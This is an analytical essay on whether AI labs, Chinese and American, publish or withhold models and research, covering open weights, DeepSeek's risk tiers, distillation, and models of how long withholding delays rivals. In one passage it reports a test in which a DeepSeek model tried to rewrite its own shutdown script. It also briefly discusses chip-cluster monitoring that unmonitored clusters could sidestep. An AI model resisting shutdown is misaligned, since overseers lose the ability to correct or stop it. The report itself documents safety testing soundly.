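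Adoption was the most visible return on publishing. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. That month, 63% of the site's new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models. Companies earn nothing directly from downloads, so they hope users will go on to buy paid services, such as Alibaba's cloud computing. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba's cloud business more customers in Southeast Asia. DeepSeek has no large cloud business and has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies instead. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether any of these strategies will make much money.

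Each lab that releases its models openly also makes it harder for the next one to stay closed. A lab that is behind and keeps its models closed has to persuade customers to pay for something weaker than the best closed model while similar models are free. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, after competitors' free models had put pressure on it. The model of Mladenovic and colleagues can't reproduce this effect, because it assumes that a lab's gain from publishing does not depend on whether others publish.

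The Chinese government encouraged the trend, but it probably didn't start it. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open source, and a later policy document encouraged academic organisations to count open-source contributions when they assess researchers. Chinese diplomats present open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed systems. Yet DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and the premier invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Policy made openness respectable and sometimes useful, but labs would have had commercial reasons to publish without it.

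### Meta's reversal

Meta, in the United States, followed a similar strategy. It began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness cost Meta little because it did not make its money by selling access to models. He also argued that outsiders would improve Llama and that Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's system.

A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released the first model in its new Muse series as a closed model.

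Meta moved away from open releases after Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. If labs close as they approach the front, Meta should have closed after a success. The two quantities in the model explain the reversal better than rank does. Many Chinese labs had initially built on Llama, so Meta's releases greatly helped its rivals. Once Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads, Meta could also expect less attention and fewer outside improvements in return. A fall in δ and a rise in Δ would both favor secrecy at any rank. But nobody has measured either quantity, and the model is hard to refute because it can fit a leader, a follower and a change of mind. Zuckerberg's stated concern about safety may also have been sincere.

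### Chinese labs become more cautious

*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that analysts expected China's openness to come under strain. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, suggested that China might come to see such models as too dangerous to release, as the United States had with its own.

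DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest current open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The comparison determines what must happen before DeepSeek releases the weights.

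| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of unacceptable risks, safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the unacceptable level |

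The tests leave out the filters DeepSeek runs on its own servers, because downloaded weights do not include them. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without such filters and 12% with them.

The tiers build the futility argument into company policy. If a rival has already released something more dangerous, DeepSeek sees less reason to hold back its own model. A model could therefore go from L2 one month to L1 the next because another lab had published, even though the model's own abilities hadn't changed. The policy might slow the first release of a dangerous ability but would do much less to slow the second.

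DeepSeek can also interpret its rules generously, because it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis for the top tier. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, products and operations, and invites outside experts when necessary. 刘 questions whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek still describes itself as committed to open source.

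MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, launched its M4 model the day DeepSeek announced its policy and planned to release the weights some weeks later (ifanr, *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*, 2026). In the company's own tests, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. The article, published in the state-run Global Times, presents the changes as responsible conduct and quotes a Beijing researcher who sees stricter thresholds but no retreat from open source.

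Both companies were restricting models. On the day it launched M4, MiniMax described the model's new attention mechanism and explained how it cuts the memory needed for each word fragment to a quarter. It also disclosed that it had trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them. A rival could start work on these ideas without waiting for the weights.

### What Beijing wants to keep at home

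The Chinese government had proposed restrictions of its own on October 16, 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of core technology for large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code.

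Most published research would be exempt from China's draft AI export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not when foreigners access them through a programming interface. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

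The exemption makes sense if secrecy is useless once a finding is out, but it could also encourage publication. A Chinese lab that wants to use a new method in products abroad might publish it early so that it counts as public before the controls apply. This incentive would be weaker if officials treated publication itself as an export that needs permission.

### Rank, safety or the state

Chinese labs became more cautious as their models improved, as one would expect from Mladenovic and colleagues' model. But better AI models are also more dangerous and of more interest to governments, so either safety concerns or state pressure would produce the same pattern. These explanations overlap closely in DeepSeek's tiers, where the strictest rules apply to a model once it matches the leaders in a dangerous field.

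Cryptography seems to offer an example of a trailing lab publishing while the leaders hold back. On November 20, 2026, MiniMax, the trailing lab, released papers and code for attacks that its internal AI model had helped discover, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). The company had recovered 94 private keys in a public challenge, 55 of them in cases with no published solution. On December 5 the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledged knowing of undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography already in use and said they would restrict access to the findings and withhold their research methods.

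However, the difference in what the labs had found is enough to explain this. MiniMax attacked experimental designs, old competition entries and challenge problems, and its work does not threaten the main standards. The American labs' discoveries affect systems that people rely on. Their government was also involved. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a report that the US National Security Agency had asked leading labs to pause such work and confine it to small teams cooperating with the agency.

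Whether a lab publishes harmless but valuable findings would be a better test of its motives. A lab that withholds research only for safety should still publish a way to process long texts with less compute, while a lab that wants to protect its lead should not. By this test, competition has not yet stopped Chinese labs from publishing, because DeepSeek and MiniMax both published efficiency methods with their 2026 models. However, Islam and Zaman found that DeepSeek's disclosures about pretraining have declined, which suggests a competitive motive, since safety hardly explains why a company would say less about ordinary training data. The test is also incomplete because no Chinese lab has yet had a clear overall lead to protect. MiniMax places M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open models, which is still behind the best closed ones.

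## Whether Chinese AI progress depends on research published by US labs

Any Chinese lab that builds a language model today uses the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. In that sense Chinese AI depends on American research. But the transformer paper is already public, so this dependence gives a US lab no reason to withhold its next finding. The lab needs to know whether Chinese progress would slow if American researchers stopped publishing. Citations and patents show that Chinese researchers have used American work, but not what they would have done without it.

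### What patents and papers record

The largest study, Chen and Esposito's *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), covers every field of technology. They searched the titles and abstracts of the 6.7 million invention patents that Chinese inventors filed in China for scientific phrases, then searched for earlier journal articles containing the same phrases. This linked 6.4 million of the patents to 38 million articles. They divided the credit for each phrase equally among the earlier articles that contain it, and assigned each article's share to the country where its last author works. They also traced each phrase to the first article that used it, and called the phrase new if it first appeared no more than ten years before the patent application.

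| Phrases in Chinese patents | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to Chinese articles | 1% | 26% |
| Credit to US articles | 32% | 17% |
| New phrases first used in China | 7% | 46% |
| New phrases first used in the US | 21% | 12% |

China's share of the credit overtook the American share in 2021. By 2025 China also led in AI and in seven of the ten other fields that the US government treats as critical. Older ideas still come far more often from the United States, where 41% of the older phrases were first used, compared with 3% in China. Chen and Esposito conclude that restrictions on Chinese access to American science are becoming less effective.

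This conclusion is weaker for AI than for batteries or chemistry. The credit depends on how many articles a country publishes. If one American article introduces an idea and 99 Chinese articles repeat it, China gets 99% of the credit, even if every inventor read only the American original. Tracing phrases to their first use avoids this problem, but Chen and Esposito used only articles in established journals, and AI researchers publish their most important work at conferences or online. The transformer paper came out at a conference, so the method could credit its vocabulary to whoever first used it in a journal. The article records also end in January 2024, before the first reasoning models.

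A study of AI patents alone points the other way. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents and found 876,668 in the United States up to 2023 and 651,630 in China from 2010 to 2023. They then measured how readily Chinese patents cite American ones, allowing for the number of patents available to cite:

*p* = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available).

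Suppose Chinese AI patents make 3,000 citations in a year to a stock of one million American patents, and 8,000 to a stock of four million Chinese ones. That is 0.003 citations per American patent and 0.002 per Chinese patent, so *p*, the ratio of the two, is 1.5. Chinese inventors would cite the average American patent 1.5 times as often as the average Chinese one, even though most of their citations would go to Chinese patents.

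Fang and colleagues found that *p* has risen since about 2005, with no sign that the two countries are separating. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than non-AI Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less heavily than non-AI American patents do. This imbalance is largest in algorithms and data and smaller in hardware.

Both studies can be right. A Chinese engineer may learn a method from a Chinese journal and then improve on an American company's patented version of it. But neither study captures much of what the leading labs know about training large models. Patents are public, so a lab that wants to keep its training recipe secret won't apply for one.

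Conference papers are closer to the research in question. WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and found that about 3% had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The transformer featured in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama models in 106. Alibaba's Qwen was used in 63 papers with American authors. These figures show that each country builds on the other's work, but they are weak evidence that either relies on the other's recent findings, because the transformer was eight years old by then and Llama and Qwen are downloadable models.

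China also produces more of the 100 most cited AI papers than it used to, up from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the AI Index 2026. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* gives the United States 41 as well. China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but the United States still leads in patent influence, with American patents attracting more than half of later citations, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence*.

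American secrecy distorts all these counts, because researchers can't cite work that US labs never publish. When the leading US labs publish less, the American share of influential papers falls even if American research is as strong as before. Some of China's apparent self-reliance may therefore come from US labs withholding more, and the counts can't separate that from real Chinese progress.

### From o1 to R1

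The history of reasoning models gives better evidence of what a Chinese lab can do without a US lab's paper. In September 2024 OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI published a few samples of this working, along with charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) and with more time to think. It withheld the training recipe and hid the full working from users, citing competition as one reason.

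In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A paper explained how the company had trained it, mostly using methods that had come from American labs years earlier.

| Ingredient | Earlier publication | What DeepSeek did with it |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Google, 2017 | Designed a form of attention that needs less memory |
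| Mixture of experts, where each word fragment passes through only part of the model | Google, 2017 | Used more and smaller experts |
| Writing out steps before answering | Google, 2022 | Trained the model to do so unprompted |
| PPO, a method of reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2017 | Replaced it with a cheaper method, GRPO |
| Rewards for each correct step of the working | OpenAI, 2023 | Tried them and gave them up |

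DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. PPO normally needs a second large model to estimate how well an answer is likely to do. GRPO drops that model and compares the answers with one another. The model being trained writes a group of answers to the same question, and each gets a reward *r*. The training then strengthens or weakens an answer according to its advantage:

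advantage = (*r* − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If four answers out of 16 are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the four right ones, without anyone having to show it how to reason.

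DeepSeek greatly improved its base model, V3, by rewarding it only for correct final answers and the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on several thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning, collected about 800,000 good answers, trained on those, and ran reinforcement learning again.

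American openness mattered a great deal for R1, but the American publications in the table all date from 2023 or earlier. OpenAI's contribution in 2024 was to show that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning works at scale, which the charts did without revealing the method. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a senior research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

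On the day DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published a report on its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. Moonshot had also found that simple rewards for correct answers worked without the more elaborate methods that many researchers had expected to need. That two labs reached much the same result within about four months of o1 suggests that anyone with a strong base model and a good reason to try could have found it. It was also cheap to try. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of V3.

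OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for training. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but accepted that V3's training data, which came from the web, may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But the base model DeepSeek started from may have learned partly from the outputs of American models.

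American researchers then used DeepSeek's results. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model on a number game for less than $30. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on R1's outputs and partly with GRPO. Ai2, a non-profit lab in Seattle, built the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on GRPO. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training recipes, so it is unknown whether they learned anything from the paper.

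The finding was also unusually valuable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after a turning point in April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Chinese labs worked out one of the most important methods of the period even though OpenAI withheld it.

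### Compute, copied outputs and people

Reading American publications is only one way for Chinese labs to keep up with American ones. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives three reasons why they have stayed close: their talent, their access to restricted American chips, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The paper does not list American publications among these reasons.

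Anthropic considers compute, the supply of advanced chips, the most important ingredient in AI progress. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs have made up some of the difference by smuggling chips and renting data centres abroad. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, a practice the export rules allow because they cover sales but not remote access.

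The paper also answers the objection that a shortage of chips will push Chinese labs to invent better algorithms. In Anthropic's view, better algorithms multiply compute but can't replace it, and labs need compute to run the many experiments that finding them takes. This seems right, but algorithms still matter. Suppose an American lab has nine units of compute, a Chinese lab has one, and the American lab discovers a method that doubles what each unit achieves. If it publishes the method, the labs have the equivalent of 18 units and two, and the ratio is still nine to one. If it withholds the method and the Chinese lab finds no substitute, the ratio becomes 18 to one. The more a country relies on its chip lead, the more it has to gain from withholding such a method.

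Distillation weakens that case, because a lab that sells access to a model lets others train on its outputs, even if the lab has never published its methods. Anthropic says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, training a small model on R1's outputs worked better than applying large-scale reinforcement learning, the method that had produced R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead.

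Distilling OpenAI's o1 would have been harder, because its reasoning was hidden, unlike R1's. Distillation also copies what a model can do without revealing how to train the next one, so a lab that depends on it entirely must wait for each new American model. Distillation is therefore a good substitute for published findings about a model's abilities, but a poor one for findings about how to train models more cheaply.

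Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized Anthropic's paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. His best argument is that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies, so he doubts Anthropic's claim that a new AI ability could reach the battlefield in weeks. If he is right, delaying a Chinese lab by a few months matters much less than Anthropic supposes. One reader replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI could speed up its own development, which would make the older examples a poor guide.

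Ding is less convincing on distillation. He cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's warning that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American developers, and adds that Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. Neither point shows that Chinese labs could have kept up without copying. Anthropic does have reasons to attribute their progress to copying and smuggled chips, since it competes with them and wants tighter export controls. Its account may therefore understate how much the Chinese labs discovered for themselves.

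The careers of DeepSeek's researchers suggest that Chinese labs discovered a good deal themselves. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. Most therefore had not trained in American labs, although they could read American papers.

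China's wider research workforce has grown in the same way. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a study that traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those traced, 41% worked in China, up from 27% in 2022, and 34% worked in the United States, down from 46%. The figures cover only published work, so they miss people at secretive American companies, but secrecy alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

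People can also carry findings that nobody has published. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues), a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists, found that most of those who move to China come from the United States, and that they keep working with colleagues there. There has been no mass departure from the United States, however. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up 675 leading researchers from NeurIPS 2019, and the New York Times reported that 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers among them who had been working in the United States were still there. But Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since the 2010s. A Chinese graduate who would once have joined Google may now join DeepSeek instead, and help China rediscover what Google withholds.

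### How much progress comes from algorithms

Published research can make much difference only if a good part of AI progress comes from something other than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, though compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

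Seven months earlier, Anthropic had said in a policy paper that most gains in AI performance have historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true, since the paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan was describing recent years. In the paper, Anthropic was arguing for export controls on chips, while Kaplan was explaining why training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Kaplan's statement is more relevant to the question of publication because it is more recent and draws on the company's own training records.

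Outside estimates differ widely on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold but puts the rate at 16-fold to 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025. MIRI's figure is higher partly because it includes the later stages of training and tracks the models that reach each level with the least compute.

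These rates matter most to a lab that is short of chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year, a lab with a ninth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after ln 9/ln *k* years. That is two years if *k* is 3, about 15 months if it is 6, and a little over six months if it is 60. These times assume that the smaller lab gets every improvement. With no improvements and no more chips, it would never match that model, so the practical question is how many improvements it can find itself or learn from sources other than American labs.

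Published papers supply only some of the improvements in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the best public recipe and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better recipes, which include changes to the architecture and the optimizer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better data reduced it by a factor of 12. Researchers like to write papers about architecture, so an embargo on those papers might miss the larger source of progress. However, the experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and it left out reinforcement learning, where the gains since 2024 have been large.

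The leading labs evidently believe that their unpublished methods would help others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would say this about any trade secret, but Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions about risk, so it wasn't simply suppressing bad news.

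Kaplan's disclosure also affects plans to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier proposal that treated publishing algorithms as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less compute than people had assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could use the same algorithms. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10²⁶ operations, since Kaplan was describing most of its models, not all.

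### The fast-follower argument

Some observers think China has little need to invent anything because it can be a fast follower, letting others take the risks of research and then copying what works at lower cost. Larks (2024) posted one version of this view on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. It came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who drew on remarks the physicist Steve Hsu made after a visit to China.

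The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese science rewards safe, easily cited work and discourages bold leaps.
2. It is very good at following up once someone has shown that a goal is reachable.
3. Chinese leaders are confident that they can catch up later, so they feel no urgency to get there first.
4. Therefore American breakthroughs set the pace for both countries, and an American race would create the Chinese competition it was supposed to beat.

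*The state of AI in different countries*, an older overview, similarly concludes in its summary that slower American progress would probably slow China too, because China relies heavily on foreign research.

To test the view, Gwern asked readers in 2024 to check six months later where the result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from, and after 18 months whether they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks. In early 2025 that result was DeepSeek's, but at the end of 2026 the strongest models are still American. Commenters on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* disagreed over whether DeepSeek had refuted Gwern, and one argued that it was unclear. R1 fits the second premise, since o1 had already shown the goal, but it fits the first less well, because GRPO came before o1 and DeepSeek made its own changes to attention and to the mixture of experts.

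Chinese labs may also follow because they lack chips rather than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes fast following as a deliberate plan for a country that is far behind in chip production but strong in applying technology. It adds that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2 is strong evidence that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently than American ones. A lab with few chips has little compute for experiments that might fail, so it makes sense to wait until another lab succeeds. If China's chip supply improved, the same researchers might lead more often.

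Even if Gwern is right, the argument supports slowing American research more than keeping the results secret. A fast follower can learn that something works as clearly from a product on sale as from a paper, so OpenAI would have had to keep o1 itself secret to avoid giving DeepSeek a target.

### Three years of American secrecy

The best evidence on whether Chinese labs need new American papers is that the gap between them and American labs narrowed after the American labs stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI has withheld its methods since GPT-4 in March 2023, and its main American rivals now do much the same. If Chinese labs had depended on those methods, they should have fallen further behind, but by March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, where users compare two models' answers, according to CIW's account of the AI Index.

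Several other factors complicate this evidence. American universities and non-profit labs kept publishing, Google still released many papers, and Meta gave away Llama models until 2025. Chinese labs also gained from distillation and restricted chips over the same years. A score based on users' preferences may hide a lead in harder work, and the gap might have closed even faster if OpenAI had kept publishing. But the record does rule out the strong claim that Chinese labs can't make rapid progress without the leading American labs' recipes.

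There is less evidence about what would happen if all American research went unpublished. University papers, open datasets and shared software have never stopped appearing, so nobody has seen how Chinese labs would manage without them. They are also far harder to withhold than one company's training recipe, and American labs depend on them too. Some of the ideas that American labs routinely use came from Beijing. ChinaTalk's *AI's Regulatory Future* counts Microsoft's move into China in the late 1990s among the first big links between the two countries' AI research. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab published residual connections, a way to train very deep networks, and Google's researchers built them into the transformer two years later.

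### Withholding in 2017 and now

Google could have slowed Chinese AI progress considerably by withholding the transformer paper in 2017. The paper opened a line of research that thousands of people then followed, and China had fewer leading AI researchers than it does now and no lab like DeepSeek. Google could not have kept the idea to itself forever, because researchers in Montreal had published the attention mechanism in 2014 and others were already experimenting with it. But another lab in the US or China would still have had to combine the pieces, then spend money to discover that the result kept improving with size.

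Chinese labs now have the earlier literature, experienced staff and strong base models, and they regularly publish their findings to one another. They can test a hint from an American product within months. The case for a US lab withholding a finding therefore depends much more on the particular finding than it used to.

A method like o1's is among the hardest to protect. Customers could see its effect, several labs already had the ingredients, and testing it cost little once they had a base model. Withholding should better protect methods that leave no trace in a model's answers and that labs can discover only through many expensive training runs. Examples include how to keep a very large run stable and which promising changes fail at full scale. Chinese labs are short of the compute they would need to discover these things, and they could not learn them through distillation. If Kaplan is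 right about the role of algorithms, such findings are also worth more now than when labs could make most of their progress by buying chips.

American companies already keep these findings secret without being asked, because secrecy serves both the lab and its government. A new agreement to withhold them would add little. An agreement covering work that American labs and universities still publish would add more, but the evidence that Chinese labs could not replace American research is weakest for that work.

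## How much time withholding buys, and against whom

A lab that can't keep a finding secret forever may still be able to delay its spread. The delay lasts until a rival gets the finding from a published paper, a leak or its own research, whichever comes first.

Suppose a lab has discovered a better way to train models. It would normally publish the method after six months on average, a rate of 2 a year. A particular rival would make the same discovery at a rate of 1 a year, and would learn of it through theft or a departing employee at a rate of 0.5 a year. If these routes are independent and their rates are constant, the rates add up to 3.5 a year, and the rival waits 12/3.5 = 3.4 months on average. Without publication, the total falls to 1.5 a year and the average wait grows to 8 months, so withholding delays the rival by an average of 4.6 months.

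Withholding a paper can never gain more time than the other routes allow. Even a lab that would otherwise have published today gains only 8 months by withholding. To gain more, it has to close another route. Stopping all leaks would raise the wait from 8 months to 12 if the lab also withheld the paper, but only from 3.4 months to 4 if it published as usual. Security and withholding therefore each add more time when combined with the other. Papers from other labs are another route, which is why a lone lab gained so little in the earlier example with six labs.

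In practice, the rates change over time. A rival that needs six months of experiments can't succeed in the first week, so a lab can rely on the early part of its lead more than it would expect from the average. The routes also aren't independent, because a product that shows the method works gives rivals more reason to look for it, steal it or hire someone who understands it.

### Who waits longest

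A lab that withholds a finding withholds it from everyone, although it may fear only a few people. An intelligence agency can steal a file or pay a team to rebuild what is in it, while the volunteers who maintain free software can do neither. Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, though for the release of a trained AI model rather than the publication of research.

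Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists who misuse whatever is easy to get. The model also includes defenders, who are scattered across many organisations. The lab chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access, where people use the model only through the lab or another gatekeeper
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model at once and the public gets it later
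- safeguarded open weights, with built-in refusals that a skilled user can remove
- minimally restricted open weights.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Each rate is the sum of the rates of that group's routes. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. The model gives more weight to early access than to late access, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group that must find a substitute gets this share of the value it would have had with the AI model from the start:

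share = λ/(λ + ρ).

Restriction leaves adversaries with 73% of the value and defenders with 67%. In general, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

A lab also needs to know how useful the AI model is to each group. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it would still lack one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release therefore adds an expected benefit of *q*e^(−λ*t*) at that point, where *q* is the model's usefulness to the group. Suppose λ is 2 for adversaries and 0.5 for defenders. After one year, 14% of adversaries and 61% of defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps defenders more than four times as much. If *q* is 5 for adversaries and 1 for defenders, release helps adversaries slightly more, adding 0.68 for them and 0.61 for defenders.

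Opportunists have hardly any substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. They are the main reason why fast substitution by states does not settle the matter. In a simple version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability, Commey works out how fast sophisticated adversaries must be before open release beats control. Let θ be the net harm of release if these adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with the AI model from the start. Release is better when

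λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) > θ.

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, which means adversaries take about 23 months on average to find a substitute. If they would find one sooner than that, release is better than control. Their speed doesn't matter if opportunistic misuse is severe enough to push θ above 1, in which case control is always better, or if the benefits of release are large enough to make θ negative, in which case release is always better.

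### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window succeeds if the selected defenders have their protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, then

chance of success = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries given unlimited time. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. The top row of the table is Commey's example, and the last two rows use the illustrative rates from the simulations.

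| Defenders deploy (per year) | Adversaries substitute (per year) | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 years | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 42% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.72 years | 72% |

When adversaries need three months on average and defenders need two years, lengthening the window barely helps, because even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. Helping defenders work twice as fast nearly doubles the chance of success. A lab that announces a year of early access has therefore said little about how much protection that year will provide.

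### Which policy wins in the simulations

Commey then combined all these effects, assumed that harm grows faster than the adversaries' advantage, and computed the best policy. With the illustrative values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey limited windows to two years and warns against reading the result as a recommendation.

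The next step was to vary 13 inputs together, in 2,048 combinations. Repeating this with wider input ranges changed the results considerably.

| Best policy | Share of cases, main ranges | Share of cases, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 44% | 33% |
| Defender-first window | 31% | 24% |
| Controlled access | 18% | 32% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 7% | 11% |

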